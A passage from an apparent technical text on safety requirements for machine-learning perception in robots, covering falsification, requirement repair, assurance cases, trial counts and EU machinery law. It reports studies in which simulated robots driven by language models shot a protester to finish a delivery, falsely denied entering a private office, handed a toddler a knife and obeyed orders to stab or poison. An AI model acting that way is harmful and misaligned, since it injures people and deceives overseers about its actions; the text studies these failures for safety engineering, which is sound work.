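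The likelihoods in such a tree need careful interpretation because the search deliberately looks for violations and so produces more of them than the workplace would. If 400 of 1,000 simulated runs are dark because the search found violations in the dark, the tree shows that darkness is dangerous but not how often the cell is dark. The article also doesn't report the number of runs or compare the results with a real cell, so it demonstrates the method but not how reliable the rules are.

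Other researchers vary the operator's behaviour instead of the surroundings. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) considers only behaviours that the workflow allows, ranks them by how far they depart from normal behaviour, and guides the search with a risk measure. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) first finds unsafe sequences of actions in a simplified model and then simulates them in more detail. In one sequence, the worker activates the robot in a mode that disables its safety stop, fetches a part and puts it on the table while the robot is running. Even a perfect detector would not prevent an accident in this sequence, so a test of the sorting cell should vary the operator's actions as well as the light.

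### Searching component and system together

Simulating the whole system takes time, and many of the component's errors do no harm. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search by analysing the component and the rest of the system separately before combining them. Falsification means searching for an input that makes a system violate a formal requirement. In their example, a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary car and must not hit it. Radar measures the distance over the last 30 metres, while beyond that an image classifier has to recognise the obstacle. The method has five steps:

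1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier and find the starting speeds and distances from which it avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Select the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Test the real classifier, without the simulator, on images that match this region, and collect its errors.
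5. Simulate the whole system with these errors and see which of them cause a collision.

Dreossi and colleagues made the images from a picture of a car on a desert road, sampling 1,000 combinations of the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an older classifier, tended to overlook cars in the middle of the road. In simulation, a car that started 40 metres from such an obstacle at 25 miles an hour drove into it. The misclassification was harmless from 45 metres at the same speed, but also from 35 metres at 24 miles an hour, so an engineer could hardly have picked out the dangerous errors from the list of misclassifications alone.

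In the sorting cell, the engineer would simulate the arm once with a perfect detector and once with one that is always wrong. If the arm is at the far end of the belt and moving away from the hand, it doesn't hit the hand in either simulation, so the team needs no test images of that situation and can focus on hands near the arm's path.

However, a component that is wrong only occasionally can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. Suppose the gripper carries a loosely held part and there is no hand on the belt. With a perfect detector, the arm moves smoothly. A detector that is always wrong outputs "hand" in every frame, so the arm never moves. Both versions are safe, so the situation lies outside the region of uncertainty. But a single false alarm makes the arm brake hard, which may throw the part at the operator. An engineer who uses this method should add a version of the detector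 that is wrong only occasionally.

Dreossi and colleagues also point out that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct this way. A collision may still be possible even if the search finds none.

### Choosing what to change

Once a search has found a failure, someone has to decide what to do about it. Bennaceur and colleagues propose a framework for this called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail). It starts from the relation E, S ⊢ R, in which the environment assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement. A failure within the operating conditions is a counterexample to this relation, and the framework calls it valid. A failure outside them is spurious, because it breaks an assumption that the guarantee depends on. With *D* for the assumptions, a valid failure satisfies

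$$D(\theta), S \not\models R \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_{\text{valid}}(D(\theta)) = \text{true}$$

Here *θ* stands for the settings of a scene, such as the pedestrian's size and the weather, and Φ<sub>valid</sub> is true if these settings lie within the operating conditions. The engineers group valid failures by their likely cause. They can then change the specification S, which includes the training data, the model and the controller, change the requirement R, or revise the stated assumptions and with them the operating conditions. After any change they search for failures again, because a repair may cause new ones. Bennaceur and colleagues do not guarantee that this process will end.

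They tried this on a simulated car that brakes when a detector, YOLOv5, finds a pedestrian. An evolutionary search generated scenes from a grammar of pedestrians, surroundings and behaviours. The detector, which had learned from a general image dataset, consistently failed to find children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Short distances, bright clothing and fog also caused failures. The team then compared several repairs:

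| Repair | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | A bigger version of YOLOv5 | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but processing time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and the car still braked late at short distances |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in nominal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
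| Small update | Training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Cautious braking | Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits | Stated limits on visibility, delay and confidence, with weaker guarantees under uncertainty | No measured change in the car's behaviour |

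Cautious braking is the most interesting repair for a robot cell because it leaves the detector unchanged and has the controller use weak evidence that it previously ignored. Slowing the sorting arm at low detector scores would work the same way, except for unfamiliar gloves that score near zero. Cautious braking also risks unnecessary braking. An earlier version of the car with adjusted thresholds missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often, and the paper doesn't report how often the cautious controller did so.

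The figures come from small samples in a simulator. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate between about 1% and 26%. The 1,000 training examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the simulator's graphics rather than from better detection of children.

The explanation for the larger model's late braking is also doubtful, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Either other delays grew too, or the late braking had a different cause.

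Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not separate the benefit of the framework from that of the repairs, which are mostly standard techniques. They also made all the decisions themselves, without the stakeholders the framework is meant to involve. The experiment therefore shows that the process can be carried out and that the choice of repair matters a great deal, but it does not show that REAL leads to better choices than another process would.

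### Failures that disappear on paper

Engineers need to be able to revise the assumptions, since no robot works in every condition. But they can abuse this option, because any failure stops counting once they declare its circumstances out of scope. For example, the sorting-cell detector that never finds a gloved hand breaks its limit ten times a shift if one entry in 20 is gloved. If the company adds "operators do not wear gloves" to the operating conditions, the calculated number falls to zero, but the real number is still ten unless the operators take their gloves off.

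Such a change is justified only if the new assumption is true of the workplace and something keeps it true. The rule about light meets this condition because a company can install lamps, and a light sensor can stop the arm when the illuminance falls below 100 lux. Excluding gloves is harder to justify, because operators often wear them for protection, and a ban might replace one injury with another. For the car, excluding children would be indefensible, since nobody can keep them off the streets. Excluding thick fog might be justified if the car can reliably measure how thick the fog is and not drive when it is too thick.

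Excluding a condition must also change how the robot is used. If operators wear gloves on one shift in four, a robot specified for bare hands must stand idle on that shift. A company that intends to run it anyway has not restricted the operating conditions in practice. The downtime gives managers a reason to compare the cost of the restriction with the cost of collecting images of gloved hands.

Bennaceur and colleagues count 50% fog as a plausible condition, so failures in it are valid, but they treat extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions need clearer limits. Both judgements seem reasonable, but a developer under pressure might place the limit just below the point where the detector starts to fail. The team should therefore set the operating conditions before testing. If it changes them afterwards, it should keep the failure on record with the reason for excluding it, and someone other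 than the detector's developers should approve the change. The team should take the same care when weakening the requirement, and the operators should have a say because they bear the risk.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that would expose when a requirement has been quietly narrowed. Each performance requirement must include the conditions in which it holds, and together these conditions should cover the whole intended context. If one requirement is that a car's detector must locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away when the camera has no defects, another requirement has to cover scratched or dirty lenses. In the sorting cell, a team that removes gloved hands from the detector's requirement would have to write another requirement for them, for example that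 the arm moves only at a harmless speed.

The proposal has not yet been tried in practice, and listing all the conditions is difficult. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort camera defects and disturbances into five groups and combine them only within each group. This gives 252 situations, whereas combining them across all groups would give about 80 million. The shorter list could miss a problem that arises only when a lens is scratched and the light is dim, since these conditions belong to different groups.

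A complete list of conditions is of little use if the test images do not cover it. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) suggests using a model trained on both images and text to check which of the listed features appear in a collection of unlabelled images. This might show, for example, that a test set contains no gloves. The idea has no results yet, and the checking model can also make errors.

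### Requirements that fall behind

A specification may become wrong because nobody updates it. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 automotive practitioners and three researchers. They use the term requirements debt for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate and cause extra work or lower quality later.

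One form is semantic drift, in which the documented requirements no longer match what the system does. For example, a team may retrain its model to predict where objects will move without writing down how far ahead or how accurately it must predict. Another is a validation backlog, which builds up when new software versions arrive faster than the team can test them. Safety analyses can also fall behind. One engineer said that risk scores change as tools and methods evolve, so test strategies have to change with them. Another interviewee said that safety tests once common across Europe now differ by country, which leaves companies with several versions of the same requirements.

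Any repair in the REAL experiment could create this kind of debt. If the sorting-cell team retrains its detector on gloved hands, the measured miss rate, the persistence of misses and the check of the perception contract apply only to the old version. The new detector may be worse at finding bare hands. A machine-learning engineer in the study accepted such regressions if a more important improvement elsewhere justified them. For a safety function, a regression is acceptable only if the new version still meets every limit, because better detection of gloved hands does not protect an operator with bare hands.

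Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, a list of pending revalidations and gaps in compliance. For the sorting cell, the team might record that version 4 of the detector has passed the test with gloves but not yet the restart test with a resting hand. The team could then keep version 3 in operation and enforce a ban on gloves until the entry is closed.

The study does not measure how much debt the companies had or whether it led to accidents. The interviewees described changing requirements and missing updates, which the researchers classified as debt. Most participants came from the Swedish car industry. A factory with one robot cell has fewer versions and suppliers to track, but it may have nobody responsible for maintaining the requirements after installation.

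## Robots driven by one large model

All the limits derived so far apply to a signal between the camera and the controller. In the sorting cell that signal is "hand" or "no hand", and an engineer can count how often it is wrong. Many newer robots have no such signal. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. If a VLA drives the sorting arm and the arm stops for a hand, something inside the network has responded to the hand, but the network has no output that shows whether it detected one.

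A perception contract then has nothing to bound. An engineer could write the contract for the movement command instead, so that "stop" is the only permitted command when a hand is closer than the protective separation distance. This requirement is sensible but hard to verify. Because the controller is inside the network, engineers can no longer prove its part of the argument separately and must rely almost entirely on tests.

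Asking the model whether it sees a hand does not restore the lost signal, because the model may answer "yes" and keep the robot moving. Khalastchi (2026) warns in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* that a model's account of its own reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Records of commands, times and blocked actions are better evidence.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use one model to plan the task and a second, a VLA, to turn the plan into low-level commands. In the version Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planner sends the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step, which other software can read and block. Checking these instructions is useful for controlling what the robot sets out to do, but much less useful for controlling how it moves, because an instruction like "put the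 bracket in the left tray" doesn't give the position of anyone's hand.

A specification can still apply to the robot's movements, to conditions that software checks while the robot talks and acts, and to written rules about what an action means for the people nearby.

### What the success rates of 2026 count

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled a humanoid robot's arms and hands while a second model kept track of the task. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. The Chinese press report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) gives a success rate of 96% but adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration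 or the pace of the line. Without the number of trials, the success rate is hard to interpret. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model a simulated humanoid and ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice attempts, then tried ten new scenes using the notes and code it had kept. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry into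 the washing machine.

These rates measure what happened to the objects. A box counts as shelved when it rests on the right shelf and the robot's hands are away from it. Pouring water through a coffee filter succeeds if at least 150 millilitres go through and at most 5% is spilled. The score would be the same whether the spilled water landed on the table or on someone's arm. Most of Astra's 39 failures could be harmless, like a plate that never leaves the table, and so could most of the 4% at Mercedes-Benz, but the rates do not show whether they were.

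A robot can also harm someone and still complete its task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated robot whose only task was to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. A test that checked only for delivery could count those runs as successes.

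### Limits on the movement

One remedy is to put separate software between the model and the motors. It limits speed and force and enforces a minimum distance from people, whatever the model commands. If a VLA drove the sorting arm, this software could limit it to 0.5 metres a second and stop it whenever a hand interrupted a light curtain. A programmer can specify and test such a limiter like any other conventional software, and the tests remain valid when the company replaces the model.

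A limit on distance requires knowing where the person is. If a scanner or light curtain locates the person, the design is conventional, and the large model has the same role as the part classifier. If a camera and a second neural network do this instead, the design again uses the "hand detected" signal and the limit on consecutive misses. This is an improvement, because the company can count the second network's errors.

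The greater weakness is that the limiter does not account for what the robot is carrying. A robot that gently hands someone a scalding pan at a tenth of a metre a second stays within the limits on speed and force. The distance limit doesn't prevent this either, because the designer has to relax it for handovers, which require the robot to come close.

### Harm without contact

Some failures involve no dangerous movement. Khalastchi describes several from a three-year research project with an office robot called Alice. In one, Alice came across as sulking after it invited a man who was looking at his phone to play a game and he replied, "Maybe later." The robot turned away from him, paused, said "No worries, it's all good", paused again and drove off.

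The software originally played the reply before the turn. The developers then added a language model to make replies more natural, but it also made them slower. The developers let speech and movement run independently to avoid an awkward wait. The turn then finished before the reply was ready. Each component did what its programmers intended, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

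In another episode, a host asked Alice to tell him when a visitor arrived. The two men were already talking when Alice came up about 90 seconds later and announced the visitor. The software had stored the task but not its purpose, so it could not detect that the message was no longer needed. Khalastchi is careful about calling this a defect, because announcing the visitor would have been correct if the host had wanted a formal announcement.

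These incidents are funny, but similar failures can be serious, for example when a person and a robot interpret an instruction differently. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with a resident's request in an imagined care home staffed by humanoids: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The resident presumably means comfortably warm, but a robot that takes it to mean as hot as possible could scald someone without touching them.

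Consent is easy to misread because people can withdraw it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scene in which a doctor tells the robot to continue a treatment and the patient says to stop. The robot is meant to consult a consent record, among other evidence, but a record from the morning only shows that the patient agreed then, and "stop" is newer evidence. For a robot like MammoBot, which holds patients in position, it would usually be safer to pause first and resolve the disagreement afterwards. A robot that learns from feedback could also misread people's reactions. Khalastchi points out that people may laugh at a robot's mistake, and the robot could take this for approval.

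False reassurance is worse than silence because people act on it. Suppose the operator asks a talking version of the sorting arm whether it is safe to reach in, and it says yes when it is only paused. The operator stops watching the arm and can no longer be assumed to withdraw their hand in time. Language models do make false statements about their own actions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which Claude Fable 5.1 controlled a robot and, in 62 of 100 runs, denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

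### Conditions checked while the robot acts

Software can check some of these conditions at run time. For Alice, the rule would be that after someone declines, the robot does not turn away until it has begun to reply. In temporal logic this is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{declined} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{turn}\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{reply})\big)$$

The machine controls both the turn and the reply, so it can enforce their order exactly. Only *declined* depends on a learned component, the speech interpreter. If that component interprets "Maybe later" as a yes, the rule does not apply. Enforcing the rule brings back the silent wait that the developers wanted to avoid, unless they make the reply faster.

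Khalastchi proposes a review called TRACE for finding where such checks are missing. The reviewer picks one thing the robot does to a person, changes one fact about the situation, and follows that fact through the software to see whether it could still change the action. Guide-word analysis varies a step or message in a similar way. In one example, a closed door delays a published robot that reminds a person to take medication, and the person might take it in the meantime. The published plan does not check for this before the robot speaks, although the robot's public code includes a question-asking action that could have checked.

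TRACE revealed no gap in one case, Alice's list of approved actions. A language model could interpret requests and suggest actions, but the software blocked anything not on the list. A demonstration without a robot shows why this is needed, since ChatGPT produced a plausible plan when asked for one to "ram Bob". However, Khalastchi found the list brittle and laborious to extend. The list would also be hard to apply to a VLA, which outputs movements without names, so the software would have to check the planner's instructions instead. The evidence for TRACE consists of four worked cases, three from the developer's own project, and doesn't show how many gaps another reviewer would find.

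Zhang and colleagues check an instruction before the robot acts on it. Let *C*(*q*) be the conditions that an instruction *q* takes for granted. A mismatch exists if

$$\exists\, \phi \in C(q) \ \text{ such that } \ \text{sat}_h(\phi) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \text{sat}_r(\phi) = 0$$

Here sat<sub>*h*</sub>(*φ*) is 1 if the person assumes that condition *φ* holds, and sat<sub>*r*</sub>(*φ*) is 1 if the robot's information supports it. The two values differ when, for example, someone asks for a cup of cold water but the robot detects that the liquid is hot. The other kinds of mismatch concern the logic of the task (putting out an electrical fire with water), the order of steps, social rules, and conflicts between users.

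A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence that would settle each one. The system gathers the evidence, for instance by weighing a cup or querying a smart light. The language model then revises its list, and the system discards any mismatch that the evidence does not support. If a mismatch remains, the robot asks, refuses or suggests something else. It prioritises safety first, then social rules, then conflicts between users, then efficiency.

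The team tested this on ten scenes with five runs each and compared the results with the judgement of three annotators:

| Version | Identified the right kind of mismatch | Right decision about intervening before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only after a failure | 28% | 10% |
| Language model alone | 46% | 42% |
| Full method without outside evidence | 74% | 72% |
| Full method | 88% | 86% |

The full method got 44 of the 50 runs right. It did worst when people disagreed, getting three of five runs right in both the doctor-patient scene and a scene about a family television. In a separate test using only text descriptions, it identified 58 of 60 mismatches when it had information from connected devices and 10 without it. The drop is unsurprising, because the team had removed the facts that decided each case, such as that the light was already off.

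Nearly all of the ten scenes called for the robot to intervene, so a robot that questioned every instruction would have scored well in the last column. The test is therefore a poor measure of how often the method would interrupt people needlessly. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a current one might do better on its own.

The definition also misses cases where the robot's own information is wrong. It compares what the person assumes with what the robot's information supports, so if the person assumes a hot cup is cold and the robot's sensors wrongly indicate the same, there is no mismatch and the robot hands it over. Run-time checks often depend on learned components, which also make errors. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model, which can judge when to stop pouring coffee, finds the right moment with 91.3% accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average.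 A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres in that time.

People's reactions can provide another check. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, suggest using looks, gestures and speech to detect errors that people notice but the robot misses. They advise treating these cues only as correlated with failure, since a frown can have many causes. The cues also can't reveal an error that nobody notices, such as when a false reassurance has convinced people that nothing is wrong.

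### Rules about meaning

A written rule, such as "the robot must not hand anyone a hot pan", can cover what movement limits miss. As with the definition of a hand in the sorting cell, someone has to decide the details, including how hot is too hot, whether a cool handle makes a difference, and whether pushing the pan across the table counts as handing it over. A team can then build scenes around these decisions, such as a pan just off the stove, a cold pan on the same stove, and a person wearing oven gloves, and count how often the model breaks the rule.

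A model can handle a situation safely in writing and still fail in the same situation when it has to work from camera images. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates. To apply a rule about knives and toddlers, a model has to recognise both. This is the same perception problem as with the hand detector, except that here there is no detector output to measure.

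Models also carry out openly dangerous orders. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled real robot arms and received five hazardous instructions. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Popular AI concludes that refusal is a weak safeguard against physical harm, which seems right given these numbers.

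Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone in the delivery test. If each had 30 runs in a scene, as GPT-5.6 did, its true shooting rate in that scene could still be as high as about 10%. The result also applies only to those versions.

Where possible, designers should replace a rule that the robot has to interpret with a physical limit. A mixer tap that cannot deliver scalding water protects a resident however the robot interprets a request for "toasty" water, and a locked drawer keeps a knife away from a toddler. A temperature sensor in the gripper would let conventional software stop the robot from handing over a hot pan. No such device exists for consent, so the robot or a member of staff has to ask again before each step that needs it.

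## Judging whether the evidence is enough

The person who has to accept or reject the specification has usually done none of the work behind it. This reviewer may be the company's safety manager or an engineer from an outside assessment body. For the sorting cell, the reviewer would receive a hazard table, a perception contract and a folder of test results, and would have to decide whether they justify running the arm beside a person.

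An assurance case consists of a claim (the arm is acceptably safe in this cell), evidence (test results, proofs, inspection records) and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a test report showing that a detector has a recall of 99% does not support the claim without an argument that the detector will stop the arm in time, which recall alone cannot show.

### From the cell's requirement to the detector's

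*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for building such a case for a learned component. The method has six stages, and at the end of each the developers fill in a template that becomes part of the argument. The last column applies the stages to the sorting cell.

| Stage | What the developers produce | In the sorting cell |
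|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A safety requirement for the component that mentions no learning technique or metric | The detector reports a hand entering the stop zone early enough for the arm to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model | "Hand" in at least one of the first three frames, for bare and gloved hands, at 100 lux or more |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Recordings from the cell's own camera position, with every glove in use |
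| 4. Learning | A trained model and internal test results | The network and its threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests of the model against each requirement | A count of entries in which the detector missed all of the first three frames |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the model once it is part of the system | The delay from frame to stop command on the cell's own computer |

A reviewer short of time should spend most of it on the step between the first two stages, where the system-level requirement becomes a component-level one. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector could satisfy this rule and still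 fail the original requirement, for example by drawing no boxes, or boxes that contain only the pedestrian's feet.

Other requirements have to exclude such detectors. Another of the guidance's examples requires the component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Accuracy must mean the share of people found, not the share of correct frames, for this requirement to reliably exclude the detector that draws no boxes.

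The reviewer should therefore ask whether the system would be safe with the worst detector that meets all the written requirements. Under the sorting cell's contract, that detector finds the hand only in the third frame, and the arm still stops in time. A requirement of 99% recall, however, permits a detector that misses several hands completely. AMLAS allows developers to validate the translated requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. Such a simulation is most useful if the simulated detector makes every error the requirements permit.

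AMLAS records the assumption that the component was given the right requirement and leaves the justification to the safety case for the whole system. A team can therefore complete all six stages for a detector with the wrong requirement. The requirement should also reflect what else protects the operator. A safeguard that does not use machine learning may allow a less demanding requirement, as may a person who is supposed to step in. If the team relies on a person, it has to consider that people tend to trust automation too much.

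AMLAS requires developers to consider the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%) although doctors would use it for both sexes. They also cite a study of eye disease in which a single model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Reviewers therefore need to know how the team settled disputed labels to interpret an error rate.

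The method is mainly for models that finish learning before they go into use, and Delseny and colleagues restrict their analysis in the same way. This scope excludes the ARENA laboratory's arm, which keeps learning in use, so the tested version may no longer exist by the time a reviewer reads the test report.

### How many trials

Suppose the specification allows the detector to break its limit on at most 1 in 10,000 hand entries, and a test finds no failures. Let *p* be the true probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

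$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The team therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs about 47,000 trials in total.

The requirement is about entries, so the sample size is the number of entries, not the number of camera frames. The camera takes 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but at 200 entries in an eight-hour shift, only about 21 entries happen in that time. Observing 21 entries without a failure only shows that the failure rate is below about 13%. Collecting 30,000 entries would take 150 shifts.

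Like successive frames, repeated entries by the same person in the same glove may not be independent. Suppose the company asks 30 people to reach in 1,000 times each and the detector never fails. If failures depended entirely on the person and the glove, those 30,000 entries would amount to only 30 trials, and the detector could still fail for nearly one person in ten.

The truth probably lies between 30 and 30,000. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of trials by

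$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Even with *ρ* = 0.01, the divisor is about 11. The 30,000 entries are then worth about 2,700, and the upper limit is about 1 in 900. If 300 people reached in 100 times each, the same number of entries would be worth about 15,000. More people, gloves and lighting conditions therefore help much more than more repetitions.

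The verification data also lose their value if the team uses them to improve the detector. A team that finds a failure, retrains the detector on it and passes the same test has shown only that the detector now handles those recordings.

Testing alone cannot establish very low miss rates. At 200 entries a shift, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means about one missed hand every 50 shifts, and showing a rate a thousand times lower would take 30 million entries. Adding a second safeguard is more practical. If another sensor misses at most 1 hand in 1,000, which takes 3,000 trials without a miss to show, and it fails independently of the detector, then both miss the same hand at most once in 10 million entries. The developer has to justify the assumption of independence, because two cameras with networks trained on the same images would probably miss the same gloves.

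### Who sets the level

A test can show whether the detector meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not whether that limit is acceptable. AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input. This level may come from comparison with an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users who know the setting. For the sorting cell, an obvious comparison is the same arm with a laser scanner. The detector's developers should not set the limit alone, because they know what their detector can achieve and may be tempted to choose a limit it can only just meet.

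The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and decide whether it must reduce them further. A company that builds a robot cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Where the state of the art makes one of the regulation's objectives unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The regulation sets no permitted miss rate, so the manufacturer has to propose one and defend it.

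### Standards and European law

Manufacturers often defend such choices by pointing to a standard. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the cell. The new Part 1 treats the robot "as an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), so an arm's conformity to it does not show that the cell is safe. Part 1 also excludes medical, healthcare and service robots, such as MammoBot. If a developer cites ISO 10218 in support of a hand detector, the reviewer should ask which clause deals with errors that come from training. In 2024, ISO and the electrotechnical standards body IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, but it offers guidance rather than requirements that a detector could pass or fail.

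The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, includes some learned components in its list of high-risk products. These are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether sold separately or built into a machine. The manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The body can examine a sample of the design, the manufacturer's quality system or the individual machine.

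A light curtain is in a different category, protective devices that detect people. Its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body if the design follows harmonised standards (European standards that the law recognises) that cover all the relevant requirements. The choice between a light curtain and a learned detector can therefore determine who has to approve the design.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that stopped learning before installation. The regulation's preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, concludes that most learned components count, including pre-trained and frozen ones. Intertek has a commercial interest in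 this reading, but the reading may still be correct.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released the first four chapters in autumn 2026, but the guide's editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Until that text appears, a company with a frozen hand detector would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

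Even then, the certificate may cover less than the reviewer expects. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), when a learning system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, not the complete machine. AMLAS has a similar scope. A detector could therefore have a complete AMLAS case and a valid certificate even if nobody outside the company has checked whether three frames is the right limit for this arm.

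Several general requirements of the regulation also apply to problems in the sorting cell. Manufacturers must allow for the constraints that protective equipment places on operators where its use is necessary or foreseeable, so it is hard to exclude gloves simply by saying so in the documentation. The machine must not drop or eject a part it is holding, so a false alarm that makes it throw a part towards the operator is a legal problem as well as a nuisance. If the machine keeps learning, the manufacturer must prevent any change to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. Self-evolving machines that act with some autonomy must record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. A reviewer could use these records to count misses in service.

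The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the law in July 2026, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on quality management and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. KAN, a German occupational safety body, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice.

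*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. It cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. The hand detector is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The part classifier has a different purpose, but under the AI Act's amended definition it still counts as one if its failure endangers someone. That condition could be met in the ARENA arm, which may move unexpectedly after a classification error.

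### The dispute over numerical targets

The law gives no figure, so developers and reviewers can disagree about whether the specification needs one. The argument for including a number is that it makes the claim testable. A detector that fails on 20 of 30,000 independent entries has plainly exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000, whereas nobody can prove that it lacks "high accuracy". A number also lets an engineer work backwards from the system's requirements to the component's, as Pai did for the aircraft sign detector.

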